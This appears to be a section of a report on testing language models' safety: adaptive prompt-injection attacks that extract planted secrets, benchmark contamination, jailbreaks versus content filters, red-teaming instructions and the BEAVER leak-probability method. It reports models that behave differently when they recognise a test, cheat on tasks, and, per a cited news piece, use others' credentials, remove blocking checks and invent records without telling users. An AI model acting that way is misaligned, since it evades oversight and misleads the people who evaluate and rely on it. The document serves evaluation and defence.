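Surviving an attacker that keeps adapting is better evidence for a defence than surviving the same number of fixed prompts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures while trying to extract planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacks weren't random, this result doesn't show that the leak rate is below 0.02%, as it would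 if they had been. Such a filter suits secrets that software can recognise in an answer, but it would not stop the clinic's assistant from revealing through an ordinary label that Mira's message was in its prompt.

### Test prompts that enter training

Developers can train a model on a public benchmark, and its later scores on that benchmark then partly reflect practice on the same questions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) turned HarmBench requests into between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. It measured jailbreak resistance on other datasets, so its own results avoid this problem, but later HarmBench tests of those models would not.

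Splitting the benchmark into training and test requests helps only partly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports training on 100 HarmBench requests and testing on 100 different ones in the same format. A model can't pass that test by memorising requests, but it could pass by learning what this type of jailbreak looks like. *HARC* (2026) reports that one training dataset shared topics with the test attacks but no exact prompts. Outsiders can't check for such overlap in a commercial model whose training data is secret, but they can write new requests of similar difficulty and see whether the model does noticeably worse on them.

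A model can also learn to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems tested. The overall results are public, but only authorised reviewers and researchers can see the details, which should also make the test harder to train on. According to its report, developers are likely to train models to refuse prompts with known jailbreak traits. That would be an improvement, since few customers need to write such prompts, but it might not help against an unfamiliar attack. A later version of the benchmark may measure refusals caused by the jailbreak separately from those caused by the harmful request.

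### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

Some models easily recognised StrongREJECT transcripts as tests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered four differently worded questions about each transcript and labelled at least 95% of them as tests on every question. GPT-5.4's figure ranged from 15% to 100%, depending on the question. These results may partly reflect a tendency to answer "test", since six models gave that answer about half the time in a related experiment with real coding sessions.

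Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted and behaving differently. Evidence on the second point is mixed:

- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues of reasoning models that mention being in a test. These models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned it.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.
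- Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar sessions in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test.

Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that what a model thinks a test is for matters more than whether it notices that it is being tested. Models that correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The tests and real sessions were only roughly matched, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

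Developers already distrust some test results when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case, since Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

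If a model recognizes a jailbreak test, the results may suffer less than it seems. A real attacker's many-shot prompt looks just like a tester's, so a model that refuses one because it looks like a test will probably refuse the other too. A failure could still be misleading if the model complied only because it treated the prompt as a test with no real consequences. Recognition is a bigger problem for leakage and poisoning tests, because the people they are meant to protect write ordinary prompts, which don't look like tests. For example, an assistant might withhold an obviously invented customer's password hint but reveal a real customer's.

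### The model and the product

A jailbreak that works on a bare model may fail on a product that also filters prompts and answers. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every attack they tried could be detected by at least one filter. On Mistral-7B, for example, AutoDAN succeeded 98% of the time without a filter. When a filter checked both the prompt and the answer, 37% of attempts passed both checks with OpenAI's moderation service, 13% with Llama Guard and 57% with InjecGuard.

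Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter detects it overstates the protection most customers would get, because a product usually has only one or two filters. The attacks were also existing methods built to get past a model's own training. Attackers who knew about a filter could try to evade it, although Xin and colleagues found that the attacks that escaped detection tended to work less well overall.

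Testing a model with its filters cannot replace testing it without them, or vice versa. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review of Anthropic's system card, explains that the two names refer to the same model, with classifiers added in Fable. A test of Fable therefore measures the model and classifiers together, and the result may not hold for Mythos. For an open model, the test without filters matters most, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way.

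### How instructions shape what red teamers find

A red team that reports few failures may have tested a safe model or worked from unhelpful instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined what counted as harm, while others left that to the tester.

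They then ran an experiment in which an AI attacker followed different instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic and Meta. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open models, for 22,500 attacks. The researchers removed faulty responses and had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the remaining 20,812 results.

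| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the harm to look for | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The largest difference was between sets with worked examples and sets without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the examples gave the attacker a pattern to imitate. But the researchers didn't add or remove examples themselves. Each of the five original sets either had examples or didn't, so something else about those sets could explain the gap. The same limitation applies to definitions of harm. The effect of instruction length is also hard to interpret, because long instructions had the highest raw success rate but short ones did better once the analysis accounted for the other differences.

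Feffer and colleagues had more control over the kind of harm. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Two organisations that tested different models with different instructions could therefore easily mistake an effect of the instructions for a difference between the models.

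However, the features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. The main patterns held when a frontier model served as attacker or target. But no people took part, so human red teamers might respond differently to the same instructions.

### BEAVER: bounds for a single prompt

Random sampling shows only the answers that a model happens to give. BEAVER, from Wadhwa and colleagues, instead computes limits on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt will break a rule. The rule has to be one that software can check the same way every time, such as "the answer must not contain Mira's hint". The method works through possible answers, starting with the likeliest:

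1. It runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token.
2. It takes the most likely answer that it has not yet dealt with. If the answer is unfinished, it runs the model again to get the possible next tokens. If the answer is complete, it checks it against the rule.
3. It repeats the second step until every remaining answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or until it runs out of computing budget.

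Suppose it stops at this point with the bookshop assistant:

| Answer | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A complete refusal | 0.62 | Keeps the rule |
| "Grandmother's canal boat" | 0.17 | Breaks the rule |
| Starts with "Sorry", unfinished | 0.08 | Unknown |
| Starts with "Grandmother's", unfinished | 0.03 | Unknown |
| Everything else | 0.10 | Unknown |

The probability of a leak is at least 17%. If every unknown answer were a leak, it would be 17% + 8% + 3% + 10%, or 38%. The true value must lie in this range, whereas the 1% bound from 300 tries has a 5% chance of being wrong.

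Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one answer at a time can reach the same tolerance as BEAVER with fewer runs of the model. An answer never becomes more likely as it gets longer, so any such method must extend every unfinished answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

The email test paired each of 50 prompts, which contained five example addresses each, with 200 system prompts, and drew 300 of the resulting 10,000 combinations. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a leak was above 10%. Between 145 and 162 of the 300 were risky, depending on the model. The bounds on the probability of a leak were often tight. For Qwen3-4B, the average was between 48.3% and 48.7%. BEAVER needed 15 to 26 runs of the model per prompt, while a method based on random sampling needed about 13 times as many to reach nearly the same results.

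The rule was loose enough to count lucky guesses as leaks, and exact arithmetic can't correct that. The threshold was also generous, since a prompt could count as safe with a 10% chance of a leak. Sending such a prompt ten times would give a 65% chance of at least one leak.

The results also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. From a sample of 300, they estimated with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the 10,000 prompts were risky for every model. Those 10,000 prompts ask about only 50 people, and their system prompts all use the same persona with different combinations of 20 extra sentences. The estimate doesn't cover a polite request from a customer, a prompt with 200 demonstrations or one that an attacker has adapted after reading the model's answers. Adding even one demonstration creates a new prompt, so BEAVER has to start again.

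Long answers are also a problem because there are so many ways to word them. The email answers were limited to 16 tokens. When Qwen3-4B completed computer code with a limit of 32 tokens, the average gap between the bounds was about 25 percentage points, even with a tolerance ten times stricter. A jailbreak answer of several hundred tokens could leave most of the probability unresolved. BEAVER also needs the probability of each token, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model that returns only text.

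### The case for testing with prompts

A tester who sends prompts and reads the answers needs no access to weights or token probabilities, so customers and independent researchers can examine models whose developers keep these secret. A small test can also be very cheap to run, since a few demonstrations and a question may be enough to expose a fault.

A fixed set of prompts is especially useful for comparing a model with its earlier versions. Suppose the bookshop runs the same 300 prompts before and after an update, with the same settings and judge, and the number of leaks rises from 3 to 30. The shop still doesn't know how the assistant would fare against a determined attacker, but it has good reason to stop the update. According to Infobae, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare models and catch setbacks.

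Tests like these have found serious faults. The automated attacker that failed to beat the output filter got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every planted secret, despite their default safety settings. Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. Infobae also reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which use a lot of computing power to look for failures, caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Testers can add the prompt that exposed a fault to the fixed set, to check whether a repair worked and whether a later update has undone it.
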